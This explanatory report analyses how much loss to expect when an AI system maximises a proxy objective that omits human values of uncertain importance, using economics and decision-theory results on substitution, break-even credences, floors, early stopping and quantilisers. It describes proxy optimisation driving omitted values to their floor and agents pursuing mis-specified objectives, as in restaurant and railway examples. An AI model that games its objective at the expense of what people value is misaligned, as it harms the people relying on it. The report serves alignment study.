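# Expected loss when it is uncertain whether omitted human values are essential

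## When is a value left out of an objective essential?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. People care about more things than they can measure or write down, so the objective they give a system usually covers only part of what matters. A capable system may pursue that objective at the expense of everything missing from it. How bad this is depends on whether gains in what the objective covers can make up for the losses, and often nobody knows. This report is about how much loss people should expect given that uncertainty. Work on this question draws on economics, which has long studied how far one good can replace another, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

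An attribute is one measurable aspect of the world that people may value, such as health, beauty or freedom. True utility is a function that scores a state of the world by all the attributes people value. The proxy objective, or proxy, is the function that the AI system maximises, and it includes only some of those attributes. An omitted value is an attribute that counts in true utility but is missing from the proxy. Every attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can physically reach. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point increasing one attribute reduces another.

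American primary schools are a mild everyday example. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required yearly tests in reading and mathematics and threatened schools with sanctions if they missed the benchmarks. Test scores in two subjects were the proxy for a good education, and the hours of the school week were the budget. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008), based on a survey of 349 school districts, found that 44 per cent of all districts had added time for English or mathematics while cutting science, social studies, art and music, physical education, recess or lunch. In those districts the cuts averaged 145 minutes a week, or 32 per cent. CBS News quoted Jack Jennings, the centre's president: "what schools are held accountable for is what they put the emphasis on." Still, the untested subjects stayed far above their floor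 of zero minutes. In districts that cut art and music, for example, time for them fell from 154 minutes a week to 100. Teachers and parents presumably cared about more than the scores, and nobody was maximising the scores without restraint.

### Why omitted attributes sink to their floors

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that maximises its proxy without restraint. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and true utility rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states with C at or below zero are feasible. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The proxy depends on J attributes, with J smaller than L. The system gradually moves the world from its initial state towards the highest feasible proxy score, by any route.

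Their first theorem is that if this process settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the process settled on a state with an omitted attribute, such as beauty, slightly above its floor. Lowering beauty a little would free some resources without changing the proxy score, because the proxy does not depend on beauty. Spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy does include would raise the score, so the original state was not the maximum. This happens whenever beauty uses resources that could raise the proxy score, even if the system has no aversion to beauty.

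Driving an attribute to its floor is not necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome may even be optimal. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, each with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility also ends at about 4.25. Utility falls from 6 if the world began with 3 units of each attribute, but rises slightly from 4 if it began with 2 of each, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

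The second theorem covers what happens when floors are lowered. Its condition is that, for every level u, the set of states that the cost function permits, ignoring floors, and that have a true utility of at least u is compact, which here means that the set contains its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or brings true utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee that, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level u, however low, true utility ends at or below u if the attribute's floor is low enough. Neth objects that no utility function with a worst possible level can meet the condition.

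The proof builds on the exchange argument. Among the states worth at least u, compactness ensures that one has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute can still fall below its level in that state, the system can trade some of it away for a higher score. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. In Neth's example, lowering the floor under beauty from −5 to −10 reduces the true utility that results from maximising happiness from about −0.7 to about −5.7. Happiness barely rises, because resources cap it at about 4.32.

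Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a sufficient condition for compactness that resembles ordinary diminishing returns. It holds when utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, cost always rises at some minimum rate, and each further unit of resources devoted to an attribute adds less utility, with the gain approaching zero. They illustrate this with a system that ranks content for the users of an online platform. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of the four. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and for every possible pair it ended below where it began. These results follow from the assumptions, not from measurements of a real platform, and they apply to a proxy that stays fixed while the system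 runs. Designers can also revise a proxy as they go.

Listing every attribute does not by itself remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant's AI agent has an objective that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxy scores highest when the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The paper shows only that such proxies exist and leaves open how often training would produce one. Omitting an attribute is the extreme case of the same fault, because the proxy then favors giving up any amount of that attribute for the smallest gain elsewhere.

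### Substitution

Whether an attribute at its floor is a tolerable price depends on how well other goods can replace it. Economists express this by the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. The standard formula keeps that elasticity the same at all levels of the goods:

U = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the amount of attribute i, which cannot be negative, and wᵢ is its weight; the weights are positive and sum to one. The number r is at most 1, and the elasticity is 1/(1−r). Teaching notes from WiNDC, an economic modelling project at the University of Wisconsin, write the same relation as r = 1 − 1/elasticity. At r = 0, where the elasticity is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so that case is defined by the limit as r approaches 0, which is the product of the attributes, each raised to the power of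 its weight.

The table compares two attributes, x and y, with equal weights in a world that starts with 10 units of each. Utility starts at 10 whatever the elasticity. The last three columns give the amount of x that would bring utility back to 10 after y falls.

| Elasticity | Utility | y falls to 6 | y falls to 1 | y falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (r = 1) | (x + y)/2 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
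| 2 (r = ½) | (½√x + ½√y)² | 15.0 | 28.4 | 40 |
| 1 (r → 0) | √(xy) | 16.7 | 100 | no amount |
| ½ (r = −1) | 2xy/(x + y) | 30 | no amount | no amount |

With an elasticity above 1, the term for y drops out of the sum when y reaches zero, but the rest still grows with x, so enough x can always make up for the loss. At exactly 1, utility is a product, so it is zero when y is zero, however large x is. More x can still offset any partial loss of y, but the amount needed grows without limit as y approaches zero. Below 1, the exponent r is negative, so y^r grows without limit as y approaches zero, and the outer exponent, also negative, turns that into a utility of zero. In this range, even a partial loss can be impossible to offset. In the bottom row, for example, utility can never exceed 2y, so once y has dropped to 5 or less, no amount of x restores the original utility of 10.

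A value is essential when no amount of other goods can make up for its complete loss. Under the formula, this means an elasticity of 1 or less. Omitting a nonessential value can still cause a very large loss, because people may lack the resources for a replacement that is possible in principle. At an elasticity of 2, making up for the total loss of y takes 40 units of x. If only 20 units are available, utility falls to 5, half its original level.

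Whether a value counts as essential also depends on the scale used to measure it. The formula treats zero as complete loss. If an attribute cannot fall below 0.1, then at elasticity 1 a large but finite amount of x, 1,000 units, would compensate for its falling to that level. Utility in Neth's example is x + y, so happiness and beauty look like perfect substitutes. If one instead measures them by the resources they consume, 2^x and 2^y, the same preferences have an elasticity of 1, and a beauty level of zero corresponds to one unit of resources. A claim that a value is or is not essential therefore means little until someone has specified how to measure the value and what would count as losing all of it.

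### Essential values and unlimited losses

Even if nothing can replace a value, losing it may not be infinitely bad. For example, y is essential in both 2√(xy) and ½ ln x + ½ ln y, two candidates for true utility, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first can never fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much anyone can lose. The second is unbounded below, because it falls towards minus infinity as y approaches zero.

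If x stays at 10 while y shrinks from 10 to 0.001, the first function falls from 20 to 0.2 and the second from about 2.3 to about −2.3. From there the first function can lose only another 0.2, while the second drops by another 1.15 every time y shrinks to a tenth of its previous level. Yet the two functions rank all states with positive amounts of x and y in the same order, since each rises whenever the product xy does. Neth makes the corresponding point with an S-shaped curve that squeezes an unbounded utility function into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. So even a complete survey of people's preferences among guaranteed outcomes could not reveal whether their losses have a limit.

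Loss can be unlimited even when no omitted value is essential. Suppose true utility is x + y and y has no lower bound. Utility can then fall without limit as y falls, but y is not essential, because one more unit of x always makes up for one less unit of y. The loss goes unrepaired because resources are too scarce to raise x enough.

The difference between the two functions matters when there is risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. Briggs (2014), in a companion entry also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each. These probabilities can be credences, which are degrees of belief expressed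 as probabilities. A farmer with a credence of 0.7 that a crop will be worth 10 and 0.3 that it will be worth −5 has an expected utility of 7 − 1.5, or 5.5, from planting. A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to calculate this average, because it depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

Suppose a world with 10 units of x and 10 of y faces a gamble. With probability one half it moves to 40 units of each; otherwise x stays at 10 and y falls to 0.001. Under 2√(xy), the gamble has an expected utility of 40.1, compared with 20 for staying put, so it is worth taking. Under the logarithmic function, its expected utility is about 0.7, compared with 2.3 for staying put, so it is not worth taking. Yet the two functions rank the outcomes in the same order, and y is irreplaceable under both.

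### Two yardsticks for the loss

Neth distinguishes two measures of the loss from maximising a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best attainable state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss uses the status quo in place of the best attainable state. In the happiness and beauty example, the best attainable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a true utility of 6.64, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 whatever the starting state. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world began with 3 units of each. If it began with 2 of each, the actual loss is −0.25, a small gain.

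Neth uses ideal loss to decide whether learning true utility and maximising it instead of the proxy would be worth the resources needed. Actual loss is relevant to whether to run the system at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also use the starting point as their reference, in a model where true reward always lies between −1 and 1. They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that is no higher than "contemporary value", which they think of as the value of the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI system. For a coding agent at an electricity company, that is the value of running the grid as people run it now.

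The status quo is the better reference for choosing whether to switch a system on or leave it off, at least where things would otherwise stay roughly as they are, because designers who cannot write down true utility do not have the best attainable state as an option. The status quo is also the more lenient standard, since loss measured against it can never exceed loss measured against the best attainable state. From here on, "loss" means loss against the status quo.

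By that measure, the elasticity can determine whether there is any loss. In the earlier example, where the world starts with 10 units of each attribute, a system might raise x to 100 by reducing y to zero. If the elasticity is 2, utility rises from 10 to 25. If it is 1, utility falls from 10 to zero, and would still be zero if x rose to a million.

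## How can a small credence dominate the expected loss?

Designers who do not know the elasticity cannot tell whether raising x from 10 to 100 at the cost of all of y will lift utility from 10 to 25 or cut it to zero. They can still weigh the two results by how likely they think each is. Let p be their credence that the omitted value is essential. Let G be the gain over the status quo from maximising the proxy if the value is not essential, and L the loss if it is. The expected change in true utility is

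(1 − p)G − pL

This is zero when p equals

p* = G/(G + L)

and negative when p is higher. The quantity p* is the break-even credence. In the example G is 15 and L is 10, so p* is 60 per cent, and running the system is worthwhile on average unless the designers' credence is higher than that. Only the ratio of L to G matters. A loss 9 times the gain lowers p* to 10 per cent, and a loss 99 times the gain lowers it to 1 per cent. If L grows without limit while G does not, p* falls towards zero.

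Doctors face the same kind of choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to someone who has the disease and H is its harm to someone who does not. Leaving an AI system switched off corresponds to treatment. The benefit B is avoiding L if the value is essential, the harm H is forgoing G if the value is not essential, and the threshold becomes G/(G + L).

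Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using this formula when the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots, because the same event then enters both the probability and the utilities. A similar mistake here would be to let p stand for the chance that maximising the proxy turns out badly. A high floor under the omitted value makes a bad outcome less likely and also makes L smaller, so adjusting both p and L would count the floor twice. In the formula above, p is a credence about what people value, and what the system physically does belongs in G and L.

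The formula also assumes that G and L are positive. If G is negative, because the omitted good was worth more than whatever replaced it, maximising the proxy causes a loss whether or not the omitted value is essential. L can be negative even for an essential value, if the value's floor is high enough or other goods increase enough. Neth's Actual Balance condition guarantees a positive loss. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the status quo.

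Ignorance about an omission does not by itself count against the proxy. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from true utility but finds every possible difference exactly as likely as its opposite. The differences cancel in the average, so the agent maximises the proxy as if it were true utility. Armstrong then supposes the agent knows that maximising the proxy would do worse than some default policy. This knowledge breaks the symmetry, and the agent no longer simply maximises the proxy. One commenter replied that the agent might find another policy that has a very high proxy score and is not ruled out by this knowledge. With an omitted value, the asymmetry comes from the sizes of the outcomes, because scarce resources limit G but L may have no limit.

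### Two goods, three ways to be essential

Suppose one unit of resources is initially split equally between a good x, which the proxy includes, and a good y, which it omits. A system maximising x then reduces y to one millionth of a unit. If the goods are substitutes and y is worth half as much as x, true utility is x + 0.5y. It rises from 0.75 to almost 1, a gain of about 0.25.

The table compares this with three hypotheses on which y is essential. The elasticity is 1 under the square-root and logarithmic formulas and ½ under the reciprocal one. The constants scale the formulas so that a small increase in x at the start is worth the same under each. Matching the scales in another way would give different figures.

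| Hypothesis | Utility at the start | Utility at the end | Change | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes: x + 0.5y | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 | – |
| Square-root: 2√(xy) | 1 | 0.002 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Logarithmic: ½ ln x + ½ ln y | −0.69 | −6.9 | −6.2 | 3.9% |
| Reciprocal: −¼(1/x + 1/y) | −1 | −250,000 | −250,000 | one in a million |

Each p* is calculated as if its hypothesis were the only alternative to substitution, but designers are more likely to spread their credence over all the hypotheses. Suppose they put 90 per cent on substitution, 5 on the square-root hypothesis, 4 on the logarithmic and 1 on the reciprocal. Substitution contributes an expected gain of about 0.23. The square-root hypothesis contributes an expected loss of 0.05, the logarithmic 0.25 and the reciprocal 2,500. The reciprocal hypothesis therefore accounts for 99.99 per cent of the expected loss, even though the designers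 give it only 1 per cent credence, and their views on the other three hardly matter. The same happens when designers spread their credence continuously over degrees of substitutability, provided enough of it falls where losses are very large.

Under the square-root hypothesis, utility starts at 1 and cannot fall below zero, so L never exceeds 1 and p* never drops below 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent, however far the system goes. Making y harder to replace does not change this. The function 4xy/(x + y) is on the same scale and has an elasticity of ½, but it also starts at 1 and has a minimum of zero, so its p* is 20 per cent. The reciprocal hypothesis ranks all states in the same order as this function, but its loss has no limit, so its p* is one in a million.

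A catastrophe on a bounded scale behaves the same way. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI agent controls the switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains running straight on, 0.7 to one train turning unnecessarily, and 0 to a crash. The agent might have learned an objective that ranks the crash highest. If one train currently makes the unnecessary turn, handing over control gains 0.2 if the agent learned the right objective and loses 0.7 if it learned the faulty one, so the break-even credence in the faulty objective is 22 per cent. If these values are right, a railway manager with a credence of 1 per cent would hand over control, which may be a reason to doubt that a crash is only 0.7 worse than an unnecessary turn.

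### How fast the loss grows

Even if the loss is unlimited, a tiny credence is decisive only if the loss grows quickly enough. The next table shows p* for different final levels of y.

| Final level of y | Gain if substitutes | p*, square-root | p*, logarithmic | p*, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 71% | 71% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 33% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.245 | 23% | 13% | 1% |
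| 0.001 | 0.2495 | 21% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| One millionth | 0.25 | 20% | 3.9% | 0.0001% |
| One billionth | 0.25 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.0000001% |

Under the logarithmic hypothesis, each tenfold cut in y adds 1.15 to the loss, which is enough for a modest credence to change the decision. Someone with a credence of 5 per cent should let the system take y to 0.01 but not to one millionth. Beyond that, the threshold credence p* falls very slowly. It reaches 1 per cent only when y is below 10⁻²², and 0.1 per cent only when y is below 10⁻²¹⁷. Even if resources comprised all the atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰, and the system left only one for y, p* would be about 0.27 per cent. So although the logarithmic loss has no limit in principle, no physical process could make it large enough for a credence of one in a million to change the decision.

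Under the reciprocal hypothesis, each tenfold cut in y makes the loss about ten times larger, and p* ends up roughly equal to the final level of y. The loss could also grow at an intermediate rate. If it grows with 1/√y, for example, then on the same scale p* is about one in 2,800 when y reaches one millionth. In general, if the loss grows in proportion to 1/yᵏ, a tenfold cut in y eventually divides p* by 10ᵏ. Designers therefore need to judge how steeply the loss rises as y runs out, as well as whether y is essential. Evidence about small changes near the status quo is little help with this, because the square-root and logarithmic hypotheses give almost the same p* when y falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

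Research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, has found a similar dependence on shape. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy score as the true goal plus a random discrepancy, and model optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose score exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal keeps rising with the threshold. It falls towards its minimum in another case, where the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values are relatively common) and large discrepancies tend to accompany poor outcomes. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter in one version of this case, and to about an eighth in a version with a lighter tail.

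The goal in that second case starts with an average of 1 and cannot fall below zero, so the expected loss never exceeds 1, however quickly the goal collapses. The same limit holds under the square-root hypothesis. Other assumptions remove it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites a result of El-Mhamdi and Hoang in which the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. The paper also argues that developers cannot know in advance which case they are in, because the case depends on a goal they cannot write down mathematically.

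### Floors and early stopping

The same table shows the effect of a floor on y. If y cannot fall below 0.01, L stops growing once y reaches that value, however powerful the system is, and p* stays at 23 per cent under the square-root hypothesis, 13 per cent under the logarithmic and 1 per cent under the reciprocal. A floor of 0.1 raises these to 33, 28 and 10 per cent. A floor makes little difference if the loss was already limited, but a large one if it grows quickly. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, p* is a thousand times smaller if the floor is one millionth than if it is one thousandth.

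Stopping early has the same effect as a floor at the level where the system stops, and it gives up little. If the system stops when y reaches 0.1, it achieves a gain of 0.20 out of a possible 0.25. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, stopping there also reduces the loss from 250,000 to about 1.8, so nearly all of the loss comes from pursuing the last fifth of the gain.

Stopping early can even remove the conflict between the hypotheses. In the example, an equal split is the best state under all three hypotheses on which y is essential, so any shift towards x lowers utility under each of them. If the world instead starts with 0.2 of x and 0.8 of y, shifting resources towards x raises utility above its starting level under every hypothesis, as long as y stays above 0.2. A system that is certain to stop before y falls that far therefore raises expected utility, whatever credence each hypothesis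 has. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. If the proxy includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and the system wastes nothing, then raising the proxy also raises true utility within some neighbourhood of the starting point.

It is hard to know where that neighbourhood ends. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y together cannot exceed 20. The world starts with 2 units of x and 10 of y, for a utility of 22. At first the system uses idle resources, and utility rises to 30 when x reaches 10. Each additional unit of x then displaces a unit of y, and utility falls to 20 by the time y is gone. Someone who knew that utility was a weighted sum and that exactly one good was missing from the proxy still could not say when to stop without knowing the missing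 good's weight and the amount of idle resources. Neth adds that the harm may appear only after a delay. For such reasons, *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends stopping with a safety margin instead of trying to find the turning point.

Cross and colleagues favour another way of holding back, the quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Suppose it considers every way of splitting the unit and picks from the tenth with the most x, so that y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Then p* is 28 per cent under the square-root hypothesis and 19 per cent under the logarithmic. Under the reciprocal hypothesis it is zero, because values of y very close to zero, though rare, produce losses so large that the expected loss is infinite. With a floor of one millionth on y, p* becomes 0.8 per cent,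 about 8,000 times its level for a full maximiser. Randomness therefore helps a great deal if something else already limits the loss, but it cannot limit a loss that grows this fast.

### When the gain grows too

The example keeps total resources fixed, which caps G at 0.25, but a capable AI system might create resources. Suppose it expands the total from one unit to ten while still leaving y at one millionth. If the goods are substitutes, the gain is 9.25. The break-even credence rises to 90 per cent under the square-root hypothesis and 65 per cent under the logarithmic one, even though y is essential under both. Under the reciprocal hypothesis it rises to about one in 27,000, which is still small. With such abundance, a small credence can therefore still dominate the expected loss if the loss grows fast as y shrinks, but not if the loss has a limit or grows slowly.

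*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how much risk of human extinction from advanced AI a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth. With what Growiec and Prettner consider realistic risk aversion, even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending to reduce it, and if the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. This conclusion reverses only if people's utility at each moment can grow without limit as they become richer, because the expected gain can then outweigh the loss. Even then, the planner would spend a remarkable amount to make extinction less likely. The planner weighs survival against wealth, so the model does not measure the value of any particular omitted good, but it does show that assumptions about the upper end of the utility scale can matter as much as assumptions about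 the lower end.

### Several omitted values

Most objectives leave out many things. Suppose that there are n omitted values, and that each is essential with credence p, independently of the others. The chance that none is essential is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is essential is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one omitted value is essential is 9.6 per cent for ten values, 39 per cent for fifty and 63 per cent for a hundred. Four values are enough to exceed the logarithmic threshold of 3.9 per cent, and 23 to exceed the square-root threshold of 20 per cent. So even where the loss has a limit, designers who think each omission is probably harmless may have reason not to maximise the proxy.

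The gain also grows with the number of omitted goods, since sacrificing more of them frees more resources, but it grows less than the chance that at least one is essential. Suppose the unit starts out divided equally among x and nine omitted goods, each worth half as much as x if they are substitutes. Moving everything to x gains 0.45, compared with 0.25 when there is one omitted good. If the loss is 1 whenever at least one of the nine is essential, p* rises from 20 to 31 per cent. As the number of omitted goods grows, p* approaches one third, while the chance that at least one is essential approaches certainty.

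The expected loss depends on how losses combine. If utility is a product, losing one essential value brings it to zero and losing another makes no difference, so what matters is the probability that at least one omitted value is essential. If each essential value instead brings a separate loss of L, the expected total is npL. For a hundred values at 1 per cent each, that is L, compared with 0.63L if only the first loss counts.

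Independence is a strong assumption, because some facts about people affect whether many values are essential. For example, people may be able to adapt to the loss of almost anything. Suppose designers think there is an even chance that they can, in which case none of a hundred omitted values is essential. Otherwise, each value has an independent 2 per cent chance of being essential. The credence for each value is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is essential falls from 63 to 43 per cent. If the hundred values were certain to be either all essential or all replaceable, that chance would be 1 per cent, the same as for a single value.

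## What has economics shown about uncertain substitutes and unlimited losses?

Environmental economists have studied both uncertain substitutes and potentially unlimited losses. In *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, Gollier (2018) studied what nature is worth to later generations when nobody knows how well other goods will replace it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) studied how much people should give up to guard against a climate catastrophe of unknown severity. Under some assumptions, both economists arrived at infinite values.

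### Nature with uncertain substitutes

In the late 17th century, French officials expanded oak forests so that the navy could build ships two centuries later. By then, as Gollier recounts, steel had replaced oak. People now have to decide how much to spend on protecting water or biodiversity without knowing whether future technology will replace either.

In Gollier's model, an economy makes a single consumption good from economic capital (machines, labour and knowledge) and a service that nature provides. The two inputs combine according to the constant-elasticity formula. Let c be consumption, y the amount of the natural service, and β the number 1 divided by the elasticity of substitution. The amount of consumption that people would give up for one more unit of the service is then proportional to

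(c/y)^β

If β is 0, the inputs are perfect substitutes and the value of a unit never changes. A β of 1 means an elasticity of substitution of 1, and a β of 2 means an elasticity of substitution of ½. The service is essential when β is 1 or more. Economists also call β the income elasticity of the service's value, because a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises that value by about β per cent.

Suppose consumption grows tenfold over a century while the natural service stays constant. If β is certain to be 1, a unit of the service becomes 10 times as valuable. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the value either stays the same or rises a hundredfold, and the average is about 50 times today's value. The uncertainty multiplies the expected value by about five, although the average β is still 1. Even if the probability that β is 2 is only one in eleven, and β is otherwise 0, the average is 10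 times today's value, the same as when β is certain to be 1.

This is because 10^β is a convex function of β, meaning its graph curves upwards. Moving β from 1 to 0 lowers the value by 9, but moving it from 1 to 2 raises the value by 90, so the errors do not cancel. The same happens if the elasticity itself varies, since even odds between an elasticity of ½ and one of 1½ give an average of about 52. The size of the effect depends on how much scarcer the service becomes relative to consumption. If consumption only doubles, even odds between a β of 0 and one of 2 give an average of 2.5, compared with 2 when β is certain to be 1.

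If economic growth is uncertain, a service with a high β is worth most when people are rich and least when they are poor and need help most. Investors pay less for assets with this pattern, which lowers the service's present value. Gollier proves that in this model the convexity effect always outweighs this reduction, so widening the uncertainty about β without changing its average raises the present value of a future unit of the service. Raising the average can raise or lower that value, so the model does not imply that a service is always worth more when it is harder to replace.

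The value can become infinite if beliefs about β follow a normal distribution. For a given β, the present value of a unit delivered in t years contains the factor exp(½bβ²t), where b is the yearly variance of the growth of consumption relative to the service. The probability of an extreme β falls roughly as exp(−β²/2v), where v is the variance of beliefs about β. Once t reaches 1/(bv), the value rises with β at least as fast as the probability falls, so the average over β is infinite.

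Gollier's calibration puts this date 64 years away. It assumes that consumption grows by 2 per cent on average in ordinary years, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each year also has a 1.7 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which cuts consumption by 30 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Beliefs about β have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A unit of the service due in 40 years is then worth about half as much as a unit today, but a unit due in 45 years is worth about 49 times as much. The date is so close because outcomes in catastrophe years vary so widely. Without catastrophes, the date would be 2,500 years away under the same beliefs about β.

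The present value is infinite only if every β is treated as possible. A bell curve gives some probability even to a β as high as 50. In this calibration it also gives about 2 per cent to values below zero, which the constant-elasticity formula does not allow. If β has a highest and a lowest possible value, the present value is finite at every date. The convexity result does not depend on such extremes, since it holds in the tenfold example, where β is either 0 or 2.

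### The dismal theorem

Weitzman takes the utility function as known and treats the outcome as uncertain. In his two-period model, consumption is 1 today and C about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^−η, where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to provide one more unit in the future with certainty. Apart from discounting for time, the answer is the expected value of C^−η.

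If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread is known, this expectation is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so the true spread could always be much larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which has a similar middle but fat tails, where the probability of an outcome falls only as a power of its size. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, gives an example in which an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average has a probability of 0.13 per cent under a bell curve and 1.5 per cent under one fat-tailed distribution.

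Expected marginal utility is then infinite, a result Weitzman calls the dismal theorem. For example, if η is 2 and the probability is inversely proportional to the tenth power of the drop in the logarithm of consumption, a drop of 20 is about a thousand times less likely than a drop of 10, but marginal utility is 485 million times higher. More observations make the probability fall faster, but however many there are, marginal utility eventually rises faster than the probability falls.

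The theorem requires only that η stay above zero as consumption approaches zero, so it covers the utility function 2√C, for which η is ½. That function never falls below zero, so the loss can be limited even when the price of the first guaranteed unit of consumption is infinite. When η is above 1, utility is unbounded below, and the expected loss is infinite too.

A drop of 10 in the logarithm would leave people with 0.005 per cent of today's consumption, far too little to live on. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives D from the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying values a statistical life at $10 million. Let λ be this value as a multiple of consumption per person. Weitzman assumes here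 that η is above 1, and if η is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ).

Studies of individual risk suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman expects λ to be much higher for the loss of civilisation or of life on Earth, but does not know how high. The table shows the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe. Weitzman gives the result for a λ of 1,000, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

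| λ | Minimum consumption, D | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

With a minimum in place, expected marginal utility is finite, but it grows without limit as λ does. The result therefore depends on λ, which Weitzman thinks people can at best hope to estimate to within about a factor of ten.

### How fat is the tail?

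*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Weitzman puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes consumption extremely close to zero much more likely than a fat tail on consumption itself would. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^k. Expected marginal utility is then infinite only if η is at least k + 1.

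Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second dataset on consumption in richer countries. The estimates range from about 2.3 to 4.5. With a k of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show. For falls of more than 70 per cent, k is about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4, closer to the η of 3 used in Gollier's calibration.

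Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this argument in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Past data show the middle of a distribution fairly well, but they contain too few extreme events to show how quickly the tail thins out. This applies to Nordhaus's evidence too, since wars and slumps in single countries reveal little about a collapse of the whole world economy. The same shortage of extreme events means that the data cannot establish that the tail is fat, either. Conte and Kelly find no empirical work that contradicts a fat tail, but they know of no study that has tested for one directly in estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

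From 22 climate studies and an allowance for further feedbacks, Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. Nordhaus objects that this method averages the studies' upper limits, giving a study with ten observations as much weight as one with 10,000. Nordhaus also argues, from ice cores covering 400,000 years, that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Such a limit would rule out the infinite result in Nordhaus's version of the model.

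Even a firm limit on warming would leave the damage uncertain. Economists often assume that warming of T degrees multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + kT²), with a constant k fitted to small temperature changes. Weitzman compares this with exp(−kT²). If both formulas are set so that 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 2.5 per cent, they nearly agree at 5°C. At 30°C, consumption falls to 21 per cent of its level without warming under the first formula and to 2.6 per cent under the second.

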